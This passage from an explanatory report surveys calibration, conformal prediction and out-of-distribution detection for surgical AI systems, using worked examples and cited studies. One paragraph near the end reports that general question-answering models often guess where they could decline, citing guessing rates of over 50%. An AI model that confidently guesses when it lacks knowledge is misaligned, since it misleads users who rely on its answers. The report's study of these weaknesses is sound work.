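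Recalibration assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. If the calibration cases come from the standard operation, this means assuming that the model's scores will be wrong in the same way during the new one. Temperature scaling can't check this because it uses only the scores. Two frames that both score 99% will both become 91% at a temperature of 2, even if one shows the anatomy from an angle that no training video used. To detect the difference, a system has to examine the image or the model's internal response to it, as the methods in the next section do. Temperature scaling also doesn't change how the model ranks the answers within a case, so if it ranks the wrong one of two vessels first, it will still do so afterwards.

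### Borrowing from related procedures

The overlay was right in seven of its first ten operations with the new procedure. Suppose it had also been right in 90% of 1,000 earlier cases, spread across several other procedures. Its developers could ignore those cases and estimate 70% accuracy for the new procedure. If they instead combined all the cases, the total would be 907 correct out of 1,010, and the new procedure would hardly affect the estimate.

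*Partial pooling* is a compromise between these two. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* gives each procedure its own true accuracy and assumes that these accuracies are spread around a common average. The estimate for a new procedure starts at the average and moves towards the new results as they come in. In a simple version, the earlier procedures count as *w* imaginary cases with accuracy *m*. If *k* of *n* new outlines are correct, the estimate is

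(*wm* + *k*) / (*w* + *n*).

If the earlier procedures have the weight of 20 cases, the estimate after ten operations is (18 + 7)/30, or 83%. If they have the weight of two, it is (1.8 + 7)/12, or 73%. After all 20 operations, with 17 correct, the estimates are 88% and 85%. The weight matters less by then because there are more new cases and because the later results happened to be close to the old average.

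Choosing the weight means judging how similar the new procedure is to the earlier ones. A weight of 20 implies that true accuracy varies between procedures with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and a weight of two implies about 17 points. A full hierarchical model estimates this spread from the earlier procedures, but three or four procedures give only a rough estimate and can't show that the new operation belongs in the same group. In the invented example, surgeons reach the organ from a different side, which is a reason for a low weight because the overlay has to recognise the artery in an unfamiliar view. A new stapler that rarely appears near the artery might justify a high weight.

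Too much weight also makes the estimate look more certain than it should. With a weight of 20, the model gives a 95% probability that the true accuracy is between 68% and 94%. But 20 of the 30 cases behind that range are imaginary, and if the new procedure is unlike the old ones, the range is too narrow. Developers should choose the weight before they see the new results, so they can't pick one that gives the figure they want. They could also report the estimate under several weights.

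Partial pooling can also combine several hospitals' results for the same new operation. Suppose an overlay is right in 19 of 20 cases at one hospital and 11 of 20 at another, where the endoscope is different. The combined figure is 75%, which describes neither hospital well. If each hospital's estimate gives that average the weight of 20 cases, the estimates become 85% and 65%. The estimate for a third hospital would start at 75%, but with a lot of uncertainty, because the first two differ so much. More patients at those two hospitals would do little to reduce that uncertainty, so the developers would need data from more hospitals.

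A model can also use visual knowledge from other procedures. A *foundation model* learns general patterns from a large, varied dataset, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. In *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures*, Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained ZEN on 4.3 million frames from more than 4,780 videos, covering over 21 procedures, then adapted it with only one to five labelled videos per task. ZEN was better than other surgical foundation models at outlining instruments and organs in gallbladder, rectal and prostate surgery, but only competitive with them at recognising the steps of an operation.

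These tests used few labels, but the anatomy was mostly familiar because ZEN's training videos came mainly from keyhole surgery of the abdomen. Park and colleagues also tested ZEN on questions about pituitary surgery, which was absent from its original training. It scored highest there too, although its lead was not statistically significant when they retrained the whole model for the task. This test did not limit the labels to a few videos. None of the tests therefore combined unfamiliar anatomy with few labels, although a new procedure may involve both.

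Better accuracy from five videos would still be valuable, since fewer errors mean fewer chances for confident mistakes. But these tests measured accuracy and overlap, not calibration, so a hospital would need more labelled cases to check ZEN's confidence.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a range or set that should contain the true answer at a chosen rate. For example, a hospital might use a navigation system in 19 operations and measure, once in each, the distance between the displayed and real positions of the instrument's tip. If the largest error is 3 mm, the system can report in the next operation that the tip is within 3 mm of its displayed position. If the 20 errors were equally likely to occur in any order, the newest has only a one in 20 chance of being the largest, so the range will contain the true position at least 95% of the time. This holds regardless of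 how good the navigation system is or how its errors are distributed.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the general algorithm. Let *a* be the accepted miss rate, such as 5%, and *n* the number of calibration cases.

1. Choose a score for how badly the model's output disagrees with a given answer. It could be a distance, or 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer.
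2. Calculate the score of the true answer in each calibration case.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. In a new case, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If an overlay's threshold is 0.8, the set includes every vessel that the model gives a probability of at least 20%. In a clear view, one vessel might have 97%, so the set would contain only that vessel. In a bloody view, two vessels might have 55% and 40%, and the overlay would mark both.

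The calculation in step 3 requires at least 1/*a* − 1 cases, as Mossina and Friedrich (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets*. That is 19 cases for a set coverage of 95% and 99 cases for 99%. With ten cases, a 95% target would require the 11th smallest of ten scores, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to include every possible answer. The highest target ten cases can support is about 91%.

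A result based on the minimum number of cases still isn't dependable, because the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected, and coverage from the one set it has may be higher or lower. With 19 cases, the probability that the true coverage is below *c* is *c*¹⁹. So 38% of calibration sets give coverage below 95%, and one in 20 gives coverage below about 85%.

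| Calibration cases | Score used as the threshold | Coverage that one calibration set in 20 falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest | 85% |
| 99 | 5th largest | 91% |
| 999 | 50th largest | 94% |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. A hospital that performs an operation 20 times a year would need 50 years to collect that many.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose guaranteeing a minimum coverage at a chosen confidence level, which is more informative for small samples. With 19 cases and the largest score as the threshold, a hospital could be 95% confident of at least 85% coverage. It would need 59 cases to be equally confident of at least 95% coverage, by the same formula that applies to a run of operations without an error. Zwart (2026), in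 *Conformal Tradeoffs*, offers a similar correction for models that choose between two answers. Both methods make the guarantee more realistic, but meeting it with few cases generally requires wider prediction sets.

Wide sets may be useless in surgery. Mossina and Friedrich added safety margins to a model's outlines of polyps in colonoscopy images, in steps about one pixel wide. They wanted each enlarged outline to contain at least 90% of the polyp's true area. Achieving this in 90% of images took about six steps on average and made the outlined area 1.25 times as large. For 95% of images, it took about 41 steps and tripled the area. If the outline of an artery tripled in area, it could cover the tissue the surgeon needs to cut. The method needs only the finished outlines, so a hospital could try it on a commercial overlay without access to the model.

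In *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks*, Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert (2026) tested calibration with only 20 images. They limited the average share of the true structure that the outlined region misses. Their proposed fix uses another AI model to identify pixels that look alike, then averages the probabilities across those pixels before setting the threshold. The table gives the size of the resulting region as a multiple of the original outline's size.

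| Images and method | 20% missed | 10% missed | 5% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart MRI (right ventricle), standard | 1.04 | 2.39 | 19.91 |
| Heart MRI (right ventricle), repaired | 0.94 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Heart ultrasound, standard | 0.94 | 1.39 | 8.29 |
| Heart ultrasound, repaired | 0.88 | 1.23 | 2.65 |

The jump in the last column comes from the small sample. To guarantee an average miss rate of 5% on new images, the method must allow for the next image being a total miss. With 20 calibration images, the average miss rate on those images can be at most (21/20) × 5% − 1/20, which is only 0.25%. The region must therefore include almost every pixel of the structure in all 20 images, including the hardest. The repair helped considerably, but Gaillochet and colleagues chose its settings using the same calibration images. Mossina and Friedrich warn that using calibration data to design the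 method violates the assumptions behind the guarantee.

Conformal prediction also leaves the original confidence scores unchanged. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studied AI for retinal screening, found that conformal prediction raised the coverage of one model's prediction sets from almost nothing to near the target. The model's probabilities remained as badly calibrated as before, so a display that showed them would still mislead users.

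### Why a new procedure breaks the guarantee

The argument about 20 errors in any order depends on *exchangeability*. Cases are exchangeable if every ordering of the same data is equally likely, so a case's position in the sequence doesn't help predict its difficulty. This condition fails when the calibration cases come from the standard operation and the next case comes from the new one. The guarantee can then fail by any amount, with no sign of the failure in the calculation.

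Calibrating on the new procedure helps, but the early cases may not be exchangeable with later ones. Surgeons often start with straightforward patients and take harder ones later, so calibrating on early cases would make the ranges too narrow. Surgeons also improve with practice. If the ten correct outlines at the end of the invented series came from better camera work, a threshold based on all 20 operations would make the ranges wider than necessary. Multiple frames from one video also can't replace separate cases.

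Even when the cases are exchangeable, the coverage guarantee holds only on average. Angelopoulos and Bates describe prediction sets that always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never do for the other 10%, which gives exactly 90% coverage. If a hospital used the new procedure in one of every ten operations, the sets could miss the right answer in all of those operations and still have 90% coverage overall.

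Developers can calibrate separately for each procedure, but then each needs its own 19 cases for a 95% target. They can also weight the old cases by how closely they resemble the new ones. For a calibration case with input *x*, the weight is P(*x*) in the new procedure divided by P(*x*) in the old. This suits covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. It requires a good estimate of the ratio, and the old data must include some inputs like the new ones. No weighting can help if the new camera's images are unlike any in the calibration set, or if the operation changes the risk for patients whose records look the same. To allow for gradual change, developers can instead give recent cases more weight, but this reduces an already small effective sample.

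*Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (2021) uses other tasks to learn both a good score and a way to predict the threshold, then adapts both with the few examples available for the new task. For surgery, this would require labelled cases from a range of earlier procedures. Like partial pooling, it would also depend on a judgement that the new procedure resembles the earlier ones closely enough.

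*When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) tested a way to improve confidence on surgical video. The system checks for the critical view of safety, three conditions surgeons should meet before clipping anything during gallbladder removal. It either confirms that the view is adequate or asks the surgeon to verify it. Three experts had rated each video. Standard calibration was meant to confirm no more than 10% of inadequate views on average. In a test on 300 videos from 18 countries, the system calibrated this way wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 videos (21%) in which one expert had accepted the view and the other two had not.

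Greater accuracy may not help when experts disagree about a view. Xiang and colleagues proved, for an idealised panel of experts, that among rules with the same average rate of false confirmation, the one that confirms the largest number of adequate views also confirms the largest number of disputed ones. Disputed views tend to be those that a larger share of experts would accept, so a model that is better at predicting expert opinion gives them higher scores.

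Their alternative sets a threshold strict enough to keep false confirmations below 10%, with 90% confidence, in every important group, including disputed videos and those from each camera vendor and country. It confirmed only 2 of the 39 disputed videos. In development tests, the limit also held for vendors and countries left out of the calibration, which is encouraging for hospitals with different equipment. But the share of adequate views it confirmed on time fell from 35% to 10%, and about half of the views it confirmed in the test were inadequate.

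All of these videos showed gallbladder removal. To apply the rule to a new procedure, developers would need at least 22 calibration videos in each protected group. Only 135 of the 700 development videos were disputed, so at that rate developers would need about 114 recordings to find 22 disputed ones.

### Conformal forecasts of instrument paths

In *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the first use of conformal prediction in surgical guidance. Their model uses 64 frames of pituitary surgery video to forecast the direction and length of the instrument's movement over the next eight. They aim to display a heatmap of where the instrument is likely to go. They had videos of 144 patients, recorded at several centres over ten years. They used 77 to develop a model that detects anatomy and instruments, 57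 to develop the forecasts, six for calibration and four for testing.

They compared standard conformal prediction, which gives every forecast a range of the same width, with a version based on quantile regression. In the quantile version, a neural network estimates a lower and an upper limit for each forecast, and the conformal step then moves these limits outward or inward by a fixed amount. The table gives lengths as a fraction of the image's size.

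| Forecast and method | Coverage, 60% target | Width | Coverage, 70% target | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, standard | 59.7% | 78.5° | 69.8% | 111.9° |
| Direction, quantile regression | 59.5% | 69.3° | 69.4% | 103.5° |
| Length, standard | 59.5% | 0.25 | 67.9% | 0.31 |
| Length, quantile regression | 60.4% | 0.19 | 69.2% | 0.24 |

Average coverage was close to the targets, but coverage varied across the 20 times Sangalli and colleagues reshuffled the calibration and test data. With the standard method, coverage for length had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. They attribute the variation to noise in the recordings, such as moments when surgeons take an instrument out of view.

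A useful forecast has to get both direction and length right, and separate ranges don't guarantee that. With quantile regression and a 70% target for each range, both contained the truth only 45.8% of the time. The Bonferroni correction splits the allowed 30% miss rate between the two ranges, so each has to contain the truth 85% of the time. With this correction, both ranges contained the truth 70.0% of the time, but the range of directions grew to 212.7°. A randomly placed arc of that width would contain the true direction 59% of the time.

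Both targets are also far below the 95% in the invented example. Sangalli and colleagues treated the many video sequences in the calibration set as exchangeable, but the sequences came from six patients. If each patient counts as one case, six cases can support a target of at most 86%. The training, calibration and test videos all showed the same kind of operation, so the experiment doesn't show how the ranges would perform on a new kind. Sangalli and colleagues leave violations of exchangeability to future work.

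In their published reply to reviewers, Sangalli and colleagues said they chose conformal prediction partly for its speed. It adds a simple calculation to a single run of the model. Some other methods run several models, or one model several times, which could delay live guidance. The researchers also acknowledged that the ranges are "not especially tight" and that nobody has defined how tight they would need to be. Surgeons helped design the heatmaps, but the study did not test whether the heatmaps helped anyone operate.

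## How can a system recognise an unfamiliar operation?

Recalibrated scores and conformal ranges can both fail on a new procedure with no sign of the failure in the calculation. *OOD detection* separately checks whether a case resembles the training data. A detector gives each image or patient record a number that should be higher for unfamiliar cases, and flags the case when the number passes a threshold. A detector's AUROC is the chance that it gives a random unfamiliar case a higher number than a random familiar one. A value below 0.5 means that the detector usually gives the unfamiliar case the lower number.

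### Output probability and entropy

The cheapest signal is the model's own confidence. A model that chooses among several answers computes a raw score *z* for each, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

A detector can flag an image when the highest probability is low. It can also flag one when the *entropy*, −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, is high, which takes every answer into account. If an overlay assigns probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1% to three candidate vessels, the entropy is 0.15. It rises to 0.85 for 55%, 40% and 5%, and reaches its maximum of 1.10 when all three vessels are equally likely. Neither measure needs another run of the model, so neither delays live video.

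The formula that converts raw scores into probabilities can produce high confidence for unfamiliar images. The probabilities must add up to 100% across the answers available to the model, and they depend only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 10, 5 and 5 give the first answer a probability of 98.7%. Scores of 1, −4 and −4 give the same result, although the image matched every answer much less well. A 2026 Vanderbilt Health article on AI for pathology gives the example of a network trained to tell African mammals apart, which may label a South American jaguar a leopard with high confidence.

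In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in surgical images. They trained a classifier to name the instrument in frames from human gallbladder removals, then tested it on frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs. When it labelled an instrument as a grasper, the average probability it gave that label was 79% on the gallbladder frames and 94% on the kidney frames. A detector that used low confidence as the sign of an unfamiliar operation would have rated the kidney frames as more familiar.

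### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. In *Monte Carlo dropout*, developers leave dropout on while the model is in use and run it many times on the same image. Each run uses a slightly different network, and a wide spread of answers indicates doubt. If an overlay's probability for one vessel is 95%, 93% and 96% in three runs, the answer hardly depends on which parts are switched off. Probabilities of 95%, 40% and 70% would indicate much more doubt.

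The repeated runs delay the markings. At 24 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 42 milliseconds. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, 20 runs in sequence take 200 milliseconds, so the markings lag about five frames behind the picture. Developers can avoid most of this delay by using dropout only in the last layer, because the earlier layers then run only once.

Switching off parts of a network, known as dropout, can also make its answers worse. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) tried dropout in the last layer of a model that guides a robot in reshaping soft tissue. The robot failed all ten trials, even though the tasks were familiar.

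Dropout misses an unfamiliar image when all the partial networks respond to the same misleading feature. Every run might label a robotic instrument a grasper because its jaws look like a grasper's. In Gutbrod and colleagues' tests, dropout detected unfamiliar surgical images no better than the output probability from a single run.

### Deep ensembles

A *deep ensemble* is a group of models, often five, that developers train separately for the same task, usually on the same data but from different random starting settings. The models tend to agree on images like those in the training data, because training pushed them all towards the same answers, but nothing in training forced them to agree on other images.

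Entropy can separate disagreement between the models from doubt they share. The method takes the entropy of the models' average prediction and subtracts the average of their individual entropies. The remainder measures how much the models disagree, and researchers use it to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The table applies this method to the yes-or-no question of whether a marked vessel is the artery.

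| Probabilities from five models | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The top row might come from a frame in which blood hides the vessel, and the middle row from a camera angle that no training video used. The bottom row could be a correct answer or a shared mistake. Suppose the artery was the large vessel on the left of the picture in every training video. When surgeons approach the organ from the other side, a large vein appears there instead. All five models learned the same shortcut from the same videos, so they all mark the vein as the artery with 95% confidence. Their disagreement is zero, so the detector does not flag the mistake.

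Training the models on videos from different hospitals could make such shared mistakes less likely, but it can't help if no hospital has recorded the new approach. An ensemble also multiplies the computation required. If one model takes 10 milliseconds per frame, five run in sequence take 50, which is longer than the gap between frames. Running them in parallel avoids the delay but needs about five times the memory and processing power.

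### Ensembles in surgical robots

Thompson and colleagues replaced dropout with an ensemble of five models in their tissue-handling robot. Each model compares the tissue's current shape with a target shape and predicts how the robot's gripper should move and turn. The robot follows the average of the five predictions. All five models learned from 11,566 simulated movements of a soft box, and the trials used chicken and beef.

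The robot succeeded in all 20 trials with good grasping points and simple targets. Thompson and colleagues then created unfamiliar cases by having the robot grasp the tissue in a poor place, setting targets that needed several movements in sequence, such as a fold, or using tissue shapes absent from training. The robot failed 14 of these 15 trials.

The amount of disagreement among the models hardly distinguished successes from failures. The change in disagreement after the robot's first movement was a better signal, because disagreement fell more in trials that went on to succeed. Thompson and colleagues chose thresholds using 30 trials and tested them on 40 others. If the disagreement didn't fall far enough, a person took over by remote control. The robot would have failed 21 of the 40 trials on its own.

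| Disagreement about | Failures missed, out of 21 | False alarms, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 | 4 |
| Rotation | 2 | 8 |
| Either | 1 | 9 |

With the position threshold, the robot and the person together reached the target in 38 of 40 trials, compared with 19 for the robot alone. The threshold missed two of the robot's 21 failures, and in both the disagreement fell as it normally did before a success. The miss rate was about 10%, but its 95% confidence interval extends to about 30%.

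Thompson and colleagues chose the thresholds using chicken and did not need to adjust them for beef. Changing the task had a larger effect. In ten further trials, a person controlled one robotic arm and the models controlled the other. The position threshold, which had been the better one, triggered seven calls for help when only one trial needed it. The rotation threshold triggered one call, correctly. Only one of the ten trials involved a failure, so the comparison shows little about missed failures, but it does show that a threshold can become much too sensitive when the task changes. None of these tasks was a surgical procedure, so the experiment can't show how the method would perform on a new surgical procedure.

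In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested an ensemble of models on a simulated robot that had to push a needle into a practice pad. The models were *diffusion policies*, which start with random movements and gradually refine them into a plan that suits the camera image. They learned from about 100 simulated demonstrations. At each step, the system compared the models' disagreement with the level in familiar runs, using a statistical test with a 5% significance level.

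The unfamiliar cases were a dropped needle, a poor camera angle and a pad that moved during the task. In the dropped-needle test, the robot lost the needle at step 8, but the detector didn't flag the loss until step 30. Empleo and colleagues suggest the delay arose because the robot's arm and the pad hid most of the needle, so the picture changed little when it fell. The detector flagged the poor camera angle for most of the task. It often didn't flag the pad moving before insertion, which was reasonable because the demonstrations included many pad positions, but it did flag the pad moving after insertion.

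Empleo and colleagues ran each scenario between 8 and 27 times but applied the test to the highest disagreement across the runs, so the results don't show how often the detector would catch the problem in a single run or raise a false alarm. The system only displayed its flags and did not hand over control. Every run used the same simulated stitch, so no procedure was new.

The suturing study also describes a case in which disagreement between models is harmless. If a robot can safely go around an obstacle on either side, some models may plan a path to the left and others to the right. The detector may then flag an ordinary situation. Averaging the two plans could also send the robot straight into the obstacle.

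### Distance in feature space

Before a neural network gives an answer, it converts an image into a list of numbers called *features*. Images that the network treats as similar have similar features. Distance methods record the features of the training images and measure how far a new image's features are from them.

The *Mahalanobis distance* allows for the way features vary together. Suppose a model has only two features. Across its training frames, they have averages of 5 and 3, standard deviations of 1, and a correlation *r* of 0.8, which means that they usually rise and fall together. If a new frame's features differ from the averages by *a* and *b*, the squared distance is

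*d*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*) / (1 − *r*²).

Frame P has features of 7 and 5, so *a* and *b* are both 2, and *d*² is (4 + 4 − 6.4)/0.36, or 4.4. Frame Q has features of 7 and 1, so *a* is 2, *b* is −2, and *d*² is (4 + 4 + 6.4)/0.36, or 40. Both frames are a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the average, and neither has an extreme value for either feature. But Q combines a high first feature with a low second one, which hardly ever happens in the training frames.

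If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of familiar frames will have a *d*² below 5.99, from the chi-squared distribution for two features. P passes this threshold and Q doesn't. A detector for a classifier usually calculates the distance for each known answer and uses the smallest.

Real models have hundreds of features. With 500, the detector has to estimate 125,250 variances and covariances, and frames from only 40 patients may be too alike to give accurate estimates. Once it has the estimates, the detector adds little delay because it needs only one run of the model and some multiplication per frame.

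*Towards Integrating Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation into the Radiotherapy Workflow* (Teichmann, Datar and colleagues, 2024) applies a chi-squared threshold to a system that outlines organs on pelvic CT scans so that radiotherapy can avoid them. The researchers used the system's uncertainty scores, rather than its features, to calculate the Mahalanobis distance. Their method flagged 92% of scans with hip implants and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary scans. A peer reviewer asked whether the scores follow a normal distribution, since the threshold depends on that. Metal implants are also conspicuous on a scan, and a new surgical approach may change the image much less.

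The *nearest-neighbour* method makes no assumption about the distribution. It measures the distance from a new frame to the closest training frame or, to reduce the influence of a single odd frame, to the tenth closest, for example. If the stored frames nearest to P and Q have features of (6, 4) and (5, 3), the distances are 1.4 for P and 2.8 for Q. The method has to store and search many frames. A hundred hours of video at 24 frames a second contain 8.64 million frames, which would take up about 17 gigabytes with 500 features each, so developers would normally keep only a sample. The system could also use the stored frames to show the surgeon the past cases most similar to the present one.

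Distance methods can detect only differences that appear in a network's features. Training a network to recognise instruments does little to make those features represent the background, so they may stay the same when the tissue is unfamiliar.

### How the methods did on other operations

Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detection methods on their instrument classifier, without retraining it. The classifier had learned from six gallbladder operations at one hospital. For a mild change, they used frames from the same operations that contained surgical smoke. For a larger change, they used gallbladder operations with different instruments, bowel surgery and the robotic kidney operations on pigs. The most distant images showed bowel polyps and cataract surgery. The table gives AUROCs for six of the methods. The energy method uses the overall size of the classifier's raw scores, which softmax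 discards.

| Method | Smoke | Other instruments and operations | Polyps and cataract surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Energy | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

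The first three methods were no better than chance at detecting other instruments and operations, and worse than chance on eye surgery and polyps. Nearest neighbour did little better. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the features of the unfamiliar pig-kidney frames lay mostly near those of graspers, which were familiar to the classifier.

Gutbrod and colleagues call the promising results in the last row potentially misleading. The method combines distances from several layers of the network, including early ones that record colours and edges, so it may be detecting a different camera rather than a different operation. The surgical results can't separate these explanations, because the other operations in the test also differed in how the images looked. In a parallel test on microscope images of tumours, which could separate them, the method was almost perfect when the scanner, laboratory,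 species and cell type all changed, but much weaker when only the cell type did. By analogy, it might miss a new operation that a hospital performs with its usual camera.

The method also relied on images that a hospital would not have before its first case of a new operation. It learned how much weight to give each layer from a set of familiar and unfamiliar images, and the unfamiliar ones came from the same datasets as those in the test.

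Even the best method struggled with moderate smoke, which often covered only the areas of the picture that had no instruments and that the classifier had learned to ignore. Results on ordinary photographs are a poor guide to choosing a method, because methods based on output probabilities did better on photographs, while distance methods did better on medical images.

The bowel, kidney and eye operations were new to the classifier, although surgeons had performed them for years. This makes the test a closer match to a new procedure than the robot experiments were. But the test used selected still frames rather than whole operations, and the classifier only named instruments.

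Another experiment suggests that the part of a system that recognises what is in the video most needs checking. *SurgStreamer* (Xiang, 2026) describes an assistant that watches for events the surgical team has asked about, such as the appearance of a clip applier. One part recognises tools, actions and stages of the operation, and another decides whether they match the request. Xiang trained the second part on gallbladder surgery and tested it on pituitary surgery. Given correct descriptions of the video, it scored 0.947, against 0.938 for a version trained on pituitary surgery. The main limitation was recognising what was in the unfamiliar video. A detector that examined only the second part would miss such errors, because the decision would be valid for the wrong description it was given. Xiang measured how well the system transferred to another operation, but not whether it could recognise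 that the operation was unfamiliar.

### Why the training task matters

If features record only what a task requires, a model trained for a different task might be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested this on fetal ultrasound images in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. The main task was to identify whether an image showed the abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. They also trained models to identify the scanner, the type of ultrasound image or the mother's weight group, using information stored with each image. They trained five models for each combination of the four tasks and eight ways of measuring uncertainty, for a total of 160.

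Some unfamiliar images showed the same four views but came from another hospital, or from clinics in Africa with less advanced scanners. The models trained to identify the scanner detected these best with almost every measure of uncertainty. Other unfamiliar images showed different parts of the fetus. The models trained to identify the view were by far the best at detecting those from the original dataset, but the scanner models were slightly better on those from the other hospital, perhaps because some of them were also taken with different equipment or settings.

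These results make sense because a model that identifies scanners has to use texture and noise, while one that identifies body parts does better by ignoring them. Similarly, an overlay trained to find an artery under all kinds of lighting might be poor at detecting a new camera. Its developers could add a small model that identifies the camera, which would need only equipment records as labels. This model would not help to detect a new operation performed with the old camera.

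Wong and colleagues had the system withhold its most uncertain identifications of the view and measured the accuracy of the rest. Uncertainty from the view models was a better guide to which answers to withhold than the best detectors were, even for images from other scanners. An image from an unfamiliar scanner can still be easy to identify, so flagging it would only withhold a correct answer. The study did not involve surgery, but its finding applies to the invented overlay, whose outlines were right in 17 of 20 unfamiliar operations. Setting a threshold for abstention is therefore a separate problem from recognising what is new.

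### Checking the declared procedure

A much simpler check works without the model. Developers list the procedures, surgical approaches, cameras and instruments for which they have tested the system. Before the operation, software checks the hospital's booking and equipment records against this list and flags anything that isn't on it. The check adds no delay to live video, and it works from the first case because it needs no recordings of the new operation. The experiments above did not include such a check, so the argument for it rests on reasoning rather than test results, and its error rate is unknown.

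Checking the name of the procedure can reveal a possible change in risk that the other methods miss. A smaller incision can change the risk of death while the patient's age, blood results and scans stay the same. If a risk model uses only those inputs, its features, its output and the agreement within an ensemble will all look normal.

The result depends on how detailed and accurate the records are. Staff may book a new technique under the old code because the hospital has no separate one. A surgeon may switch from keyhole to open surgery halfway through, or a software update may change the camera's colours without changing its model number. An operation on a patient with mirrored organs can have an ordinary procedure code. Developers could try to identify the instruments from the video instead of the records, but that brings back the earlier problem, since Gutbrod and colleagues' classifier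 mistook robotic instruments for graspers.

The two checks complement each other because records can reveal a new procedure that looks familiar on screen, while a feature distance can flag an unusual image during a procedure on the approved list.

### Doubt about an answer in words

Models that answer in sentences need a different comparison, because one answer can have many wordings. *Semantic entropy* measures whether repeated answers agree in meaning. The system sends the same image and question to the model several times, with a setting that makes the answers vary. Only the wording should change if the model has a sound basis for its answer, but the meaning is more likely to change too if the model is guessing.

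Carlini and colleagues compared every pair of a model's 20 answers. In the existing measure that they built on, *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between answers *i* and *j*, *n* is the number of answers and τ is a constant that controls how much similarity matters:

uncertainty = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(*S*ᵢⱼ/τ).

With τ = 1, a set of 20 identical answers scores −3.94, and a set of 20 answers with nothing in common scores −2.94. Carlini and colleagues flagged scores of −3.5 or above.

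The score depends on how the system measures similarity between answers. Carlini and colleagues used the overlap in wording, which can differ from the overlap in meaning. If ten of twenty answers were "clip applier is located at left top" and the other ten were "clip applier is located at right bottom", they would contradict each other but share five of their seven words. With τ = 1, the score would be −3.80, so the system would treat the answer as reliable. The system can also raise false alarms. One model correctly located a needle driver in the upper right corner of the image, but its repeated answers varied so much that it scored −3.41 and was flagged.

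Carlini and colleagues' *question-aligned* version gives less weight to answers that don't fit the question. In one example, PitVQA was asked where a pair of forceps was and described what the forceps were doing instead. The existing measure gave a score of −3.56 and did not flag the answer, while one question-aligned version gave −3.14 and flagged it. Both measures would still miss 20 answers that all give the same wrong location, just as an ensemble can miss a shared mistake. Generating 20 answers also takes much longer than generating one, which may be acceptable for a spoken question but not for every frame of video.

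The reworded questions described earlier used the same images of kidney surgery as the originals. Carlini and colleagues also tested a larger change by running all five models on pituitary surgery. They had trained two of the models, PitVQA and SurgicalGPT, on questions about kidney surgery, so the operation was new to that training, although not to surgeons. The best question-aligned version was better than the existing measure at ranking wrong answers as more doubtful for only two of the five models.

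The pituitary test also showed that a fixed threshold can transfer badly to a new operation. For PitVQA, the existing measure ranked the answers by reliability very well, with an AUROC of 0.946. But the threshold of −3.5, which Carlini and colleagues had chosen using part of the training data, was wrong for the new operation, so the measure classified only 27% of the answers correctly as reliable or unreliable.

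General question-answering models could also decline to answer when they lack the knowledge, but they often guess. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis reports November 2026 guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings. The guessing rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and refusals (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 59% will give about 18 wrong answers and decline about 12 questions, so about one in five of its answers will be wrong.

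Knowledgeable models can still guess often, and newer models don't always guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but by November it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the second-highest accuracy on the same test. The test covers general factual knowledge, so these figures don't show how often the models would guess about a surgical image.

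### Why most flags may be false

Unfamiliar operations are rare, so most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if it performs well in an experiment. Suppose 20 of a hospital's next 1,000 operations are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of those (its *sensitivity*) and 10% of the familiar ones.

| Operation | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Familiar | 98 | 882 | 980 |
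| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

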